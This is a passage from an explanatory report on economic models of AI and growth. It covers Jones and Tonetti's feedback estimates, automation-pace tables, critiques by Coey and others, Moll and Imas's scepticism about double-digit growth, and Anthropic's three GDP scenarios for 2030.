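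The method also assumes that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them.

### Two simulated futures

The second half of the paper uses the accounting to model the future. In the model, the economy spends a constant share of output on research, with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and so does research.

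Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this loop in one number, Φ (phi), which is what each 1 per cent of extra output eventually adds to output in turn. A 1 per cent rise in output raises research by 1 per cent and, with r at a third, ideas by a third of 1 per cent. In the version fitted to private business, each 1 per cent of extra ideas makes people 0.5 per cent better and machines 4.13 per cent better. The improvement in machines has a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run share of income divided by labour's, because the economy also builds more machines when they improve. Therefore

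Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

The second version supposes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. The 4.13 becomes 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 per cent, growth per person is 19 per cent a year when Φ is 0.95, 4 per cent when Φ is 0.8 and 1 per cent when Φ is 0.5.

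An economy with a Φ of 0.95 could take centuries to reach 19 per cent growth. With research growing by 3 per cent a year, half of the response of ideas to faster research takes about 23 years, and the loop has to go round many times. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the simulation based on private business has growth of only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Jones showed slightly higher numbers in May, with 2.6 per cent in place of 2.5 and income per person 15 per cent above the old trend in place of 13. (The paper dates the 13 per cent to 2060, but growth that reaches 2.5 per cent in 2075 would take until about then to produce it.)

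Even the small rise in growth, half a point by 2075, may come partly from an assumption. In the historical accounts, "other" productivity lowers growth by 0.6 points a year, and in the simulation this drag slowly fades to zero. Depending on how fast it fades, that could explain much of the rise.

The second version predicts much faster growth, and its results have changed more between drafts. In March, growth passed 6 per cent by 2030 and approached 10 per cent by 2040. In May, it was 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. However, the simulation starts in about 2020 with growth already above 4 per cent, which did not happen, so its dates are better read as delays. If machines everywhere began to improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, growth would reach 13 per cent after about 20 years,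 and income would become infinite within 40.

Jones and Tonetti run each version three times, with different assumptions about the last tasks. In the first run machines eventually do everything, in the second the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever. Growth in the third run ends up at 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private-business version the three paths look the same for 75 years, so the choice of assumption doesn't affect growth in the lifetime of most people now alive. In the computer version it determines whether income explodes by 2060.

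The value of Φ is uncertain too. It can be estimated from recent data as

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

where 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in per cent. This gives roughly 1 for private business. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it to 1.3, and changing σ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.8. If ChatGPT's pace of automation is twice too high, Φ is below 0.6 and long-run growth is little more than 1 per cent a year. The evidence therefore does not show whether a continuation of past automation would end in an explosion. The finding that any acceleration would be slow is more secure.

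### How fast machines would have to take over the rest

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if the automation of new tasks is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations show what "fast enough" means. If capital's share of income is steady and the drag has gone, growth in output per person is

0.5 + x/(1−σ)

in per cent a year.

| Remaining human tasks taken over each year (x) | Time for human tasks to halve | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
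|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% (about the pace in computer manufacturing) | 17 years | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| 21% | 3 years | 30.5% | 42.5% |

A steady pace of automation gives steady growth, however fast that pace is. For growth to keep accelerating, the pace has to keep rising. Growth of 30 per cent would require automation about twelve times as fast as the average since 1950. Tadepalli estimates that the human share of tasks in AI research halves every seven months, which is faster still, but AI research is done on computers, unlike most human work.

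In the model, x depends on how much harder each remaining task is for a machine than the one before. Jones and Tonetti fitted this pattern of difficulty to ChatGPT's history of automation. Under the fitted pattern, machines take over about a quarter of 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks when they become 1 per cent cheaper relative to people. The forecast therefore assumes that difficulty will follow much the same pattern for future tasks.

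Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, disputes that assumption and forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that earlier machines each did one job, while systems whose learning carries over from one task to another appeared only about a decade ago and have barely affected data that end between 2017 and 2023. If a robot could do general labour as well as a typical person, a small further fall in its cost would automate many tasks at once. The blogger expects such robots around 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would matter little.

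Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including caring overnight for a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. The blogger thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Historical data cannot settle the disagreement because no past machine was general enough to test it.

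Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), accepts the historical half of the paper but thinks its model of the future has little to do with AI in particular. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, but Coey argues that companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. Jones's own explanation that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce supports this argument. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so AI cannot speed up AI research more than any other kind. It has no digital workers that companies could multiply to relieve the shortage of human ones. Coey adds that AI may change λ and β, which the model holds at their historical values.

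Most of these changes would make growth accelerate sooner, but Coey does not estimate how much sooner and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". His list covers some of what Jones and Tonetti leave out and the software-loop models include. However, the software-loop models often omit the physical and personal work that makes up much of the economy.

### Why double-digit growth may not come soon

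Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows growth to explode too. But they think growth above 10 per cent is "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They describe this as their personal view and say the uncertainty is too great to call it a forecast.

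They suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years before asking how fast it will grow. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They expect most people to find such increases harder to believe than a growth rate.

For double-digit growth, they argue, five things all have to go right:

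- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on personal services, scarce physical goods or jobs too messy to automate.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research so thoroughly that technology itself explodes.

The condition on spending restates the weak-link argument. When σ is below 1, the money people save on cheap automated goods goes mostly to things that remain scarce. The cyber condition also relates to weak links. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, since breaking one link can be enough to stop the whole chain.

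The condition on research seems stronger than necessary. In the table above, automation that takes over 7 per cent of human tasks a year gives growth of about 10 per cent without an explosion in technology. The same is true of the most extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists have published.

Moll and Imas have bet that real American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 14 per cent, so the bet is a much weaker claim than the article's.

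### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three paths for the American economy up to 2030, without attaching a probability to any of them. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), and his co-author Charles Jones also built, with Tonetti, the model in which growth rises much more slowly. Anthropic sells AI, its Claude model helped with the research and writing, and the paper's estimate of how much work AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude. However, the paper sets out its calculations in full, so readers can change any of the assumptions.

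A scenario consists mainly of three numbers: the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much cheaper AI makes each one. Multiplying the first two gives the share of tasks that AI performs. The tasks are those that people did in 2024.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
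| How often people use it for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks AI performs | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of each | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth (% a year) | | under 2.5 | about 4 | 15 |

The figure of about 4 per cent is based on Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which puts growth in the substantial scenario at roughly twice its normal rate of 2 per cent. This is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, so they and Anthropic's economists disagree less than the extreme scenario suggests. The two analyses are not entirely independent, because Moll commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper, which builds on his earlier work in its treatment of capital.

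AI raises TFP by roughly labour's share of income (60 per cent) times the share of tasks AI performs times the logarithmic saving on each task. In the extreme scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14 per cent. The rest of the 32 per cent gain in GDP comes mainly from extra investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it within a year or two. GDP would grow more slowly if investors took longer to respond.

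Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher than without AI, although it would eventually be about 10 per cent higher. Research in the model depends on physical tasks that AI does not do, and new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. They assume a σ of 0.5 and exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030.

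In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed. The team surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, and the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario.

Other forecasts differ just as widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over ten years, while Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different inputs and got 0.7 points. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 per cent, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, who has advised people to expect the economy to double more than once during the 2030s. People who work at AI companies see AI change their own jobs first,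 and Moll and Imas suspect many of them extrapolate from that to everyone else's.

### What current data can and cannot settle

Total growth has not yet accelerated. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, thinks spending on AI is holding up world growth. But this spending is mostly on chips and data centres, which count as output when companies build them, whether or not AI later makes anybody more productive. This spending would look much the same in all three scenarios.

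The newsletter Import AI describes a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that puts the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the American economy. The paper estimates that the sector's output, adjusted for quality, is growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year. The sector's share of GDP stays small because its prices fall almost as fast as its output rises, as happened with computers.

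Productivity statistics are not yet enough to distinguish the scenarios. AI performed 1.4 per cent of tasks in mid-2026, which by Korinek and colleagues' formula would have raised American TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent in total since 2024. TFP normally grows by about 1 per cent a year, and its growth varies by more than that from year to year. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

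The share of tasks that AI performs should separate the scenarios sooner than GDP does. On the paper's curves, AI would perform about 1.9 per cent of tasks by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities grow and spread through the economy, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. The share of tasks would still be a poor guide to the weak links, because companies will probably give AI the easiest work first.
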